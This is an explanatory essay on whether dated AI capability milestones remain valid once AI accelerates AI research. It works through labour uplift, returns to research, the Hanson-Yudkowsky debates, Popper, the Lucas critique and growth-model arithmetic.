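# Are milestone-based forecasts of AI development valid when AI speeds up AI research?

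## What is a milestone-based forecast, and how can AI speed up AI research?

A milestone-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) names one or more levels of capability, called milestones, and gives each a date or a probability distribution over dates. One example of a milestone is an AI that can do all of a company's coding. A much higher one is an AI that beats every human expert at every intellectual task.

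A milestone needs precise wording so that people can later agree on whether it has arrived. A forecaster writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence thinks that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the time until the median forecast date (the date by which arrival is as likely as not). For example, "full automation of AI research" could mean that AIs can keep research going without humans, however slowly; that losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans; or that progress would speed up if the humans left. The same forecaster expects a couple of years between the first and second of these, and up to another year before the third.

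### Three ways to date a milestone

The simplest way to forecast AI development is to ask experts, but their answers have been unstable. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that a 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median date for human-level AI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

Another way to forecast a milestone is to extend the trend of a steadily rising number and see when it crosses a threshold that stands for the milestone. The AI Futures Project starts from the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, then counts the doublings still to go. If seven doublings remain and each takes six months, the milestone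 is three and a half years away. The same method can be applied to revenue. Leading AI companies had revenue of roughly $20 billion in late 2025, growing about 4.1 times a year, and would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. But nobody knows what revenue would count as human-level AI. With both measures, the forecaster can estimate the growth rate from data but has to choose the threshold by judgement.

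The remaining way is to lay out a series of milestones and estimate the time between them. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long human researchers would need for each step with a fixed stock of chips and no help from AI. For the step from an AI that codes like the best engineer to an AI that does the whole job of the best researcher, they guessed about four years, with a 15% chance that the first AI to code that well could already do the researcher's whole job. Adding these gaps to a starting date gives a date for every milestone. These dates were not their final forecast, because they expected AI to shorten the gaps. How it could do so depends on what drives AI progress.

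### Where AI progress comes from

Forecasters usually divide the causes of AI progress into hardware and software. Hardware means computing power, or compute, which depends on how many chips a company has, how good they are and how long it runs them. Software means the algorithms and data that turn compute into a capable AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to roughly a third each year.

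Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so doubling the chips increases it as much as doubling the efficiency. On these figures, effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. It grows more than thirtyfold if we include improvements developers make after the main training run, such as giving the model tools or better ways of reasoning, but the figure for those improvements is an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic.

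The software part is hard to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress that range from a factor of 1.5 a year, for the initial training of small models, to a factor of 10 a year, for everything that goes into a modern system. These are partly estimates of different things. Still, telling whether software progress has sped up requires knowing its earlier rate, and the literature offers no single figure for that.

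Researchers develop better algorithms by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them, running experiments and interpreting the results. The experiments take up most of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent 90% of its research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. So research has at least two scarce inputs, researchers' labour and the chips they use for experiments.

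AI can supply some of the labour, and this closes a loop:

> better algorithms → more capable AI → faster research → better algorithms

The second step uses compute and data for training. The third uses human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute to run the AI workers. A shortage of any of these can slow the loop. For example, an AI may write an experiment's code in a minute, but the experiment may then have to wait a week for chips.

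Research can also slow down without any shortages, because each discovery may leave harder ones to make. A feedback loop can therefore speed research up somewhat without making progress keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues point out that most technologies feed back into their own improvement to some extent, so what matters is how strongly. In a note on that paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link in the model is the one from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress, which is also the link a forecaster most needs to estimate.

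### Why software closes the loop faster than hardware

AI can help design chips as well as algorithms, and more capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can use to buy more chips. These feedback loops are slow because a company has to get a new chip design manufactured in bulk, then install and power the chips, before anybody can train an AI on them. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can put a better algorithm to use almost at once, on the machines it already has.

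AI could also speed up research by adding to the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all of AI research and development (R&D), companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Hiring and training that many people would take decades, if it were possible at all.

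Eth and Davidson name two obstacles that could slow a feedback loop that runs on software alone: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at the same time, and training each new generation of AI can take months. They reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments and training runs need, so both could get progressively shorter. This is plausible for experiments that work at small scale, but efficiency gains help less when researchers can only learn what they need from a very large run.

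### Labour uplift, progress multiplier and overall pace

People who say that AI makes research "three times faster" may mean any of three things, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos, has a good test for it. Suppose a company could give up AI assistance and in exchange have all its technical staff work X times faster at everything, including meetings. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would have no preference between the two.

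The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it, at fixed computing power. If five weeks of research without AI yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it, the multiplier is 5.

Overall pace is how fast AI capabilities improve from all causes, relative to some earlier period. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would be three times the 2018–2024 pace.

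An invented company shows how far apart the three can be. Its researchers, with AI, now do in a day what used to take them a five-day week, so the labour uplift is 5. The company has no more chips for experiments than it would have had otherwise. Redwood Research's rough formula raises labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45 and multiplies the results. Compute has not changed, so the progress multiplier is

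$$5^{0.55} \approx 2.4.$$

Software is only part of the story. Redwood Research puts about two thirds of AI progress down to algorithms and one third down to bigger training runs, and the training runs grow no faster than before. The overall pace is then

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.4 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.9.$$

The fivefold labour uplift has a bit less than doubled the overall pace. If a forecaster had put the next milestone four years away at the old pace, it would be about two years away at the new pace, assuming that pace holds steady. Someone who thought the overall pace had also risen fivefold would expect the milestone in under ten months.

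The constants are guesses, and Redwood Research also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those, the same company's overall pace would be about 1.4 or 2.4. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the share of progress that comes from training compute closer to half, which would lower the central figure to about 1.7. The three numbers keep the same order in all of these cases, as long as AI speeds up labour and does not change the supply of chips.

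The same shrinkage is more extreme for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI coders that write code about 100 times faster, and estimate that algorithmic progress would go about 5 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The estimate is as high as 5 because plentiful coding labour can save scarce compute. A company could give all its chips to its most urgent project for a while, since the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one ended. It could also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a range on each of these savings, multiplied them to get 5.8, and rounded down to 5, which they describe as just a guess.

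The amount of code written is an even less direct measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and the company says in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old, if coding had taken up half of a researcher's time, and if AI gave no help with the other half. The labour uplift would be the square root of 8, or about 2.8. With the exponents from the example above, R&D would go about 1.8 times faster. Employees' own reports can also overstate the gain. Someone may truthfully say that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, even though half of those tasks were not worth doing until AI made them quick.

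### The milestones in common use

Kokotajlo and Lifland split research into carrying out experiments, which is mostly coding, and choosing and interpreting them, which forecasters call research taste. They expect AI to master the coding earlier, because it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an idea was worth pursuing. The milestones in their forecast and in the AI Futures Project's later model follow that split, and then go on past the human range:

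- Superhuman coder (SC): an AI that does the best coder's work in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- Automated Coder (AC): the later replacement for SC, an AI that can take over from an AI company's whole coding staff.
- Superhuman AI researcher (SAR): an AI that does the best human AI researcher's job and makes human researchers unnecessary.
- Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR): an AI vastly better than the best human at AI research.
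- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Four of the six milestones describe AIs that do AI research. When such an AI arrives, it also changes how soon the next milestone is reached. Yet the evidence that forecasters use to date the later milestones comes mostly from a time when people did nearly all the research. That evidence may be the slope of a curve, an expert's feel for the field, or an estimate of how many years a human team would need. Is a date based on human-paced research still valid when AI does part of the research?

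## What exactly is the objection, and where does it come from?

The objection to milestone-based forecasts is really four claims, and a forecast can survive some of them while failing others. Each is about what happens once AI does a large share of AI research:

1. Spacing: the time between milestones changes.
2. Order: milestones arrive in a different sequence from the one the forecaster laid out.
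3. Meaning: a milestone no longer marks what the forecaster chose it to mark.
4. Relationships: regularities estimated from past data, such as a steady doubling time, stop holding.

When the time between milestones changes, forecasts that add up gaps estimated at a human pace of research become less accurate. One such gap is Kokotajlo and Lifland's four years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. Nobody knows the progress multiplier in advance, and it would probably rise along the way. If it were known and constant, a forecaster could correct the date by dividing the total human-paced time by it.

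A change in the order of milestones damages forecasts that time each milestone from the one before it. Suppose AI became very good at choosing experiments (research taste) before it could replace a whole coding staff (the Automated Coder). A forecaster who had timed research taste from the arrival of the Automated Coder would then have counted from the wrong event. A survey question about a single milestone would be unaffected, but people who planned to use an early milestone as a warning of a later one would get no warning.

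The claim about meaning applies to every kind of forecast, including surveys, because most milestones refer to what people do. Suppose that by the time an Automated Coder arrives, AI already does most of the programming and a company's coding staff mostly reviews its work. Replacing that staff would then be a different step from the one the forecaster had in mind, so a forecast could have the right date and still not give people the information they wanted.

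If past relationships stop holding, trend extrapolation is affected most, because it relies only on the past trend. More elaborate forecasts are affected too, because correcting the spacing between milestones requires an estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces, and that estimate comes from the same period, when humans ran the research.

However, milestones can move closer together without changing the relationship between research and progress. This would happen if AI tripled the amount of research done in a year and each unit of research produced as much progress as before. Only the shorthand "one doubling every so many months" would fail. Much of the history of the objection is an argument over whether progress depends on elapsed time or on the amount of research done.

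### Vinge's singularity

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the objection its best-known early form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that humans can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than through natural selection, which depends on animals living or dying. He thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would make a break with the human past as radical as the human break with other animals. He called this break a singularity, a point where "models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

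Despite this objection, Vinge himself forecast when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. So the objection in its original form applies only to using past trends to forecast what happens after that intelligence arrives. Separating forecasts into before and after is less helpful now than it was in 1993, because most of the milestones that forecasters use today are near or beyond greater-than-human intelligence, and because AI has begun to help with research well before reaching that level.

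Vinge had also put the idea more mildly in his earlier book *True Names*, which, as Yudkowsky (1998) recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, describes "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". If new models can be applied, forecasters can still make predictions beyond that point. But in his 1993 essay, Vinge also described science fiction writers running into an "opaque wall across the future", beyond which no model would be any use. These are different objections, and it took some years for anyone to distinguish them.

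### Two years of work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the appeal to greater intelligence in numerical terms in a post to the Extropians mailing list (Yudkowsky, 1996). He began with the rule that computer power doubles every two years. Because researchers bring about that doubling by designing computers, he restated the rule as a doubling every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. He then supposed that the researchers were themselves computers.

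Yudkowsky announced the essay "Staring into the Singularity" two days later. In the version that the blogger Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted, the middle step reads "Computing speed doubles every two years of work." Once machines match human researchers, they need two years for the next doubling. They then think twice as fast, so another two years of work takes them one calendar year, and the two years after that take six months. The total time is

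$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

On paper, computing power becomes infinite after four years. No real machine could reach that point, but finite growth is enough to make a forecast wrong. The first $n$ doublings take $4(1 - 2^{-n})$ years, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take just under four years. Under the old trend they would have taken twenty, so a forecaster who extrapolated that trend would have predicted the tenth doubling about sixteen years too late.

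Like Vinge, Yudkowsky used the ordinary trend to predict when this would start. In the text that circulated in 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress, while the version Papworth quoted gives 2021.

The economist Robin Hanson had already objected on the same mailing list that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky answered that if faster computers sped up Moore's law itself, computer power would outgrow the difficulty of any task, however fast that difficulty rose. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for the step to subjective years.

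Hanson was right about the missing argument. The series adds up to four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, the researchers' increasing speed would only offset the extra work, and computer power would keep doubling every two years. If the work grew faster than that, progress would slow down. The same uncertainty remains for AI software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by the research group Forethought, estimates that doubling cumulative research effort yields between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of software efficiency, with a median of 1.2. Growth accelerates only if that number is above 1.

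Two years later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, looked for evidence in the history of hardware. Far more people worked on computer hardware than half a century earlier, but the pace of doubling had not risen in proportion. He also did not expect that hiring twice as many people next year would make hardware improve twice as fast. This was only an impression, since Hanson asked the list whether anyone had figures. Headcount is also an imperfect stand-in for speed, because twice as many engineers have to divide the work and keep each other informed, while one engineer thinking twice as fast does not. Still, if progress simply followed the quantity of work, adding engineers should have had some visible effect on the trend.

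Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, thought Yudkowsky had misdescribed the trend because engineers had not been working unaided. Sullivan (1998) pointed out that they used each chip to lay out and simulate the next one, and probably could not have built current chips without the previous generation. He accepted that computers would take over more of the thinking, but saw no reason why this should make progress explosive when it had so far been exponential.

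This is a good reply to the claim that the old trend ends when AI is first used in research. A trend measured while AI was already helping reflects some of that help, and it may continue if the help keeps growing as it did before. The reply is weaker when AI goes from doing part of the work to doing nearly all of it, because engineers working at human speed then no longer limit the pace.

### Extrapolation, unpredictability and self-improvement

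By 2007 "singularity" stood for several incompatible ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the institute's (MIRI's) blog, sorted them out.

The school he called Accelerating Change holds that technology helps create more technology, and so progresses along smooth, usually exponential curves. The strong form of this view holds that the curves are regular enough to predict when future inventions, including AI, will arrive. Its best-known advocate, Ray Kurzweil, predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the twenty-first century would bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress, measured at the rate when he was writing. He forecast this acceleration entirely by extending past trends.

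Vinge's Event Horizon school holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future strange. The strong form of this view is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because you would have to be as smart as those minds to know what they would do.

Yudkowsky placed himself and the mathematician I. J. Good in the Intelligence Explosion school, which holds that smarter minds can design still smarter minds. In the strong form of this view, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress then happens at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, though not necessarily smoothly.

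He observed that the three schools' modest claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. According to the Event Horizon school, such a prediction can't be made, and according to the Intelligence Explosion school, progress would be much faster than it implies.

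The two schools that reject the extrapolation also conflict with each other. If nothing after smarter-than-human AI is predictable, nobody can say that progress will speed up, so a critic of milestone forecasts has to choose between the two schools. The Intelligence Explosion supports the claims about spacing and relationships, and it leaves room for a better calculation. The Event Horizon is closer to the claims about order and meaning, and its strong form rules out calculation.

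The strong form of the objection goes too far, because we can know that a stronger mind will do something, and even roughly how soon, without knowing how. Yudkowsky's own example illustrates this. He explained the school's reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that you would have to play at its level to know where it would move. He was right about the moves, but an ordinary player could still predict with great confidence that Deep Blue would win.

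### The debate of 2008

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Their disagreement over speed rested on a disagreement over evidence, namely how far growth rates produced by human researchers apply to researchers that are not human.

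Yudkowsky tested the idea on Moore's law in a chapter called *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He did not think that progress at the chipmaker Intel would fall back to the 1998 level if its engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He also did not think that chips would start doubling every 1.8 months if the engineers were given computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the design. Better computers helped only weakly, because people still did the thinking. On this view Sullivan's loop was real but weak, and a trend recorded while it was weak is little guide to how chips would improve if the engineers themselves ran on those chips.

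He compared this with a pile of uranium, in a passage reproduced in *Why AI may not foom*. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which cause an average of $k$ further splits. When $k$ is 0.99, one split leads to about a hundred in total and the reaction dies away, but when $k$ is slightly above 1, the reaction keeps growing. The physics is the same in both cases, so someone with years of good data only from piles below 1 could badly mispredict the effect of adding another brick. The analogy shows that such a change is possible, but not where AI research stands relative to the critical value. Research, unlike a uranium pile, may also have several bottlenecks that tighten as it speeds up.

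Hanson answered that tools have always improved tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to push a set of tools through rounds of mutual improvement in secret until it could dominate most industries, and he asked what would convince an investor that this could work. He argued that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

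Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's should have had a chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

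Engelbart's case is good evidence against a small team taking over the world, but it is less relevant to milestones. His tools helped people who still had to read, think and sleep, whereas the milestones describe AIs that do the work themselves, possibly in very large numbers. An AI company with a hundred thousand automated researchers might itself be a large community of builders.

The long-run growth data are more useful here. According to Hanson's *Economics of the Singularity*, also from 2008, the human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after they industrialized. The growth rate rose by a factor of nearly 300 with the shift to farming and 60 with the shift to industry. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double every three weeks to three months.

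Hanson proposed estimating the next break in growth rates from earlier ones, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to estimate it from how minds and machines work. Hanson's data contain two breaks, both much larger than the fivefold or tenfold accelerations that AI forecasters usually argue about, so he was not simply extending today's growth rate forever. Two breaks are very little evidence, and both are in economic output, which can lag far behind what is possible in a laboratory. But the record does support the modest conclusion that growth rates can hold for a very long time and then change by a lot.

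Yudkowsky (2013) later turned the dispute into a question about quantities in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using its thinking power to improve itself. Hanson had raised nearly the same question in 1996, when he said everything depended on how fast the task got harder.

### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

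An older argument would invalidate milestone forecasts whether or not AI does any research. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, set it out in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history to the extent that it depends on new knowledge. The argument would apply to AI progress, which depends on new knowledge about as much as anything does.

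The usual reply is that the pace of discovery may be predictable even when its content is not. In 1975, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. For decades it roughly did, although nobody in 1975 could have described the techniques that would be used to make chips in 1995. Similarly, a forecast of the Automated Coder concerns what an AI will be able to do, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which algorithm will do it.

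The reply works against Popper's argument as a general ban, but Moore's law is a slightly awkward example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND, describes how chipmakers turned the observation into a plan. They used the curve as the baseline for shared technology roadmaps, and they knew that a company that fell off it would fall behind its competitors. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The pace was predictable partly because thousands of people adjusted their budgets and effort to maintain it, so we can't assume it would hold if AI did the research instead.

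Popper's argument also applies, to some extent, to forecasts of the order in which AI will gain abilities. Whether AI acquires research taste before or after it can manage a large codebase depends on the content of future discoveries, because it depends on which methods researchers find. A forecaster may have decent grounds for saying that AI will be much more capable in three years without having good grounds for saying which abilities will come first.

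### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered a version of the fourth claim in the 1970s. In data from earlier decades, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. Some economists concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. When governments let inflation rise, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and the relationship shifted. By the mid-1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

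Robert Lucas drew the general lesson in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). A statistical relationship between two economic quantities reflects how people behave under the policies of the time. If the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and the relationship estimated under the old policy is no longer reliable. Lucas proposed modelling what produces the relationship, such as people's preferences and the available technology, on the assumption that these stay the same when policy changes. Economists can then work out what people would do under the new policy.

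AI research fits the critique in most respects. Suppose AI capability has doubled every six months while a company's researchers put in a steady 2,000 years of labour per year. One forecaster concludes that capability doubles every six months, and another that it doubles with every 1,000 researcher-years. Both rules fit the past. If AI then triples the research done per year, the first forecaster still expects the next doubling to take six months, while the second expects it to take two. They could not have worked out who was right from any amount of data from the steady years, because time and total effort always rose together. Yudkowsky made this argument in 1996, and when Hanson asked whether more engineers had meant faster chips, he was looking for data in which research effort per year had varied.

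The analogy is imperfect because Lucas's relationships shifted when people changed their expectations, whereas AI research could speed up from an increase in an input alone. But in both cases, a regularity can depend on conditions that never varied in the data.

The critique shows that a relationship may shift when the process behind it changes, but not that it will shift or in which direction. If research ideas become harder to find at the same rate as AI adds labour, capability keeps doubling every six months. A forecaster who simply extended the trend would then be right, despite having considered neither effect.

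AI forecasters have mostly adopted Lucas's remedy, which is to model the labour, the chips and the difficulty of the research, and derive the pace from them. This replaces the doubtful assumption of a constant pace with several doubtful assumptions that are at least easier to argue about separately. The remedy works only if the underlying quantities stay constant, and some of them may not. For example, the labour exponent in Redwood Research's rough formula is a guess about companies where people do most of the research and AI helps. It could be different for a company with a thousand times as much labour and the same number of chips. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint about a 2023 model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which includes the feedback from AI to AI research. They credit the model with making its assumptions explicit, but argue that its extra parameters, especially how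 quickly and how far AI can take over research tasks, are very uncertain and dominate the results.

### The assumption of continuity

In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues write that trend extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus that would fundamentally change the path. They do not dismiss the method, noting that similar extrapolations have done reasonably well in neighbouring fields and that the relationship between compute and model performance has been surprisingly consistent while compute grew by several orders of magnitude. They rate the trend in compute as a highly robust signal and any specific date for human-level AI as a weak one.

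"Continuity" can mean that progress never jumps or that it grows at a constant rate, and the objection requires only the second to be false. In the gradual takeoff that the researcher Paul Christiano expects, AI speeds up AI development slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically. Progress never jumps, but a forecaster who assumed a constant growth rate is still wrong, though they have time to notice. In a rapid takeoff, years of progress happen in months or weeks, possibly inside a company before outsiders see much of it. The review also describes a third position, in which scarce hardware, scarce data or diminishing returns keep the pace down for a decade or more after AI can do all the research.

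The amount of research that AI does is also not a reliable sign that the pace of progress has changed. Sarma and colleagues warn that more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its current rate. They still regard AI's share of AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and they suggest that the assumptions behind the longer timelines would need revision if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

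## When does growth theory say a past trend will stop holding?

Economists who study innovation have long dealt with the question that divided Hanson and Yudkowsky: how much progress a given amount of research buys, and how that changes as a technology matures. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers, because the easy ideas go first. The economist Charles Jones put this into an equation in 1995, and most mathematical work on AI feedback loops now starts from it. Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software and $E$ for the amount of research labour. The growth rate of software quality is

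$$g_A = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the returns to labour. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double its pace, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, the same researchers improve the software half as fast, in percentage terms, once it is twice as good. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these the stepping-on-toes and fishing-out effects.

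### A steady trend needs a growing workforce

Suppose people do all the research and their number grows at a steady rate $n$. Hiring pushes the growth rate of software up, while increasing difficulty pulls it down:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda n - \beta g_A.$$

When software improves quickly, difficulty rises faster than hiring can offset, and progress slows. When software improves slowly, hiring wins and progress picks up. The two effects balance at

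$$g_A = \frac{\lambda n}{\beta}.$$

Forecasters see a steady exponential trend in their charts, even though ideas keep getting harder to find, because the workforce keeps growing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), an economist at the research institute GovAI, uses estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. At that rate, a company of 5,000 people would have over 300,000 after five more years. For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of research effort worldwide at under 5% a year.

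The trend would have slowed even without AI's contribution to research, because companies can't keep hiring fast enough to sustain it. If hiring stopped and nothing replaced it, $n$, the growth rate of research labour, would be zero, and the trend's growth rate would drift down towards zero. Some of the labour that AI contributes will therefore only make up for this shortfall in hiring.

### What changes when AI supplies the labour

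Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $E$ is proportional to $A$. Putting that into the equation gives

$$g_A = k'A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Each doubling of software quality now multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows down if $\lambda$ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, the returns to research, with 1 as the dividing line. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for something else, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which also has its dividing line at 1.)

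The table shows how much this matters when the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | $\lambda-\beta$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ above 1 | 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | about 40 months |
| $r$ equal to 1 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months |
| $r$ below 1 | −0.5 | 17 months | almost 23 years | about 900 months |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take a little over three years, ten years or seventy-five years, depending on $r$. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is the case where $\lambda-\beta$ is 1.

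The difference is much smaller over the first two doublings, which take about 20, 24 or 29 months depending on the case. A forecaster whose next milestone is only a doubling or two away can therefore be badly wrong about $r$ and still predict a decent date. For the same reason, an observer with noisy data would learn little from the first couple of doublings about which case applies.

The table starts all three cases at the same pace, but handing research over to AI may change the pace at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or word fragments, per day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in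 runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand people such companies employ as researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, and it doesn't account for whether there would be useful work for 20 million researchers on the same chips.

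A jump like that can break a trend even when $r$ is below 1. Suppose that $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, so that $r$ is 0.5 and the feedback loop eventually dies out, and that software had been doubling every 12 months under human researchers. If automation multiplies research labour by 100, the growth rate rises tenfold. It then declines, falling below the old pace during the seventh doubling, but the first six doublings take about two years instead of six. A forecaster who extended the old trend because $r$ was low would date the milestones in that range too late, by about four years at the sixth doubling.

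Whether there will be an intelligence explosion and whether the forecast dates will be wrong are therefore separate questions. The value of $r$ determines how the rate of progress changes after automation, and the size of the initial jump determines how early the next milestones arrive. Forethought considers both speed and duration, and gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year.

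### Infinite progress in finite time

When $\lambda-\beta$ is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into the 41st month, and software quality in the model becomes infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, though critics sometimes treat it as a refutation of the whole approach. Physicists routinely use models with singularities, and they take a singularity to mean that something missing from the model must take over before that point. For instance, the software may approach a limit on its efficiency, so that the curve turns out to be the lower part of an S. If that limit is many orders of magnitude away, the model could fit for only a short calendar time and still cover a very wide range of capability, including several milestones.

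Ord adds the idea of a generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around the loop, from an AI that does research to the better AI that results. The standard equation treats feedback as continuous, but real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, for example, the volume rises about every tenth of a second. In AI the steps may last months. Ord proves that if the generation time has any lower limit above zero, growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain in each step, because only finitely many steps fit into that time. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and in his stepwise models it usually is when the feedback is strong enough.

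A minimum time per generation rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but it delays milestones less than one might expect. Suppose that each generation yields one doubling and no generation can take less than three months, roughly the length of a long training run today. In the accelerating row of the table, ten doublings would then take about 49 months instead of 40. A forecaster who expected 120 months would still be wrong by almost six years. The delay would be longer if the minimum were longer or if a company needed several generations for each doubling.

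### How large is r?

We can estimate $r$ from the formula for the steady trend. Since $g_A = \lambda n/\beta$, dividing the growth rate of software by that of research labour gives $\lambda/\beta$. In *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the conventional reasoning that if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the loop should accelerate once AI supplies the inputs. This reasoning is slightly circular, because it relies on data from the period when the old trend held to predict whether that trend will break.

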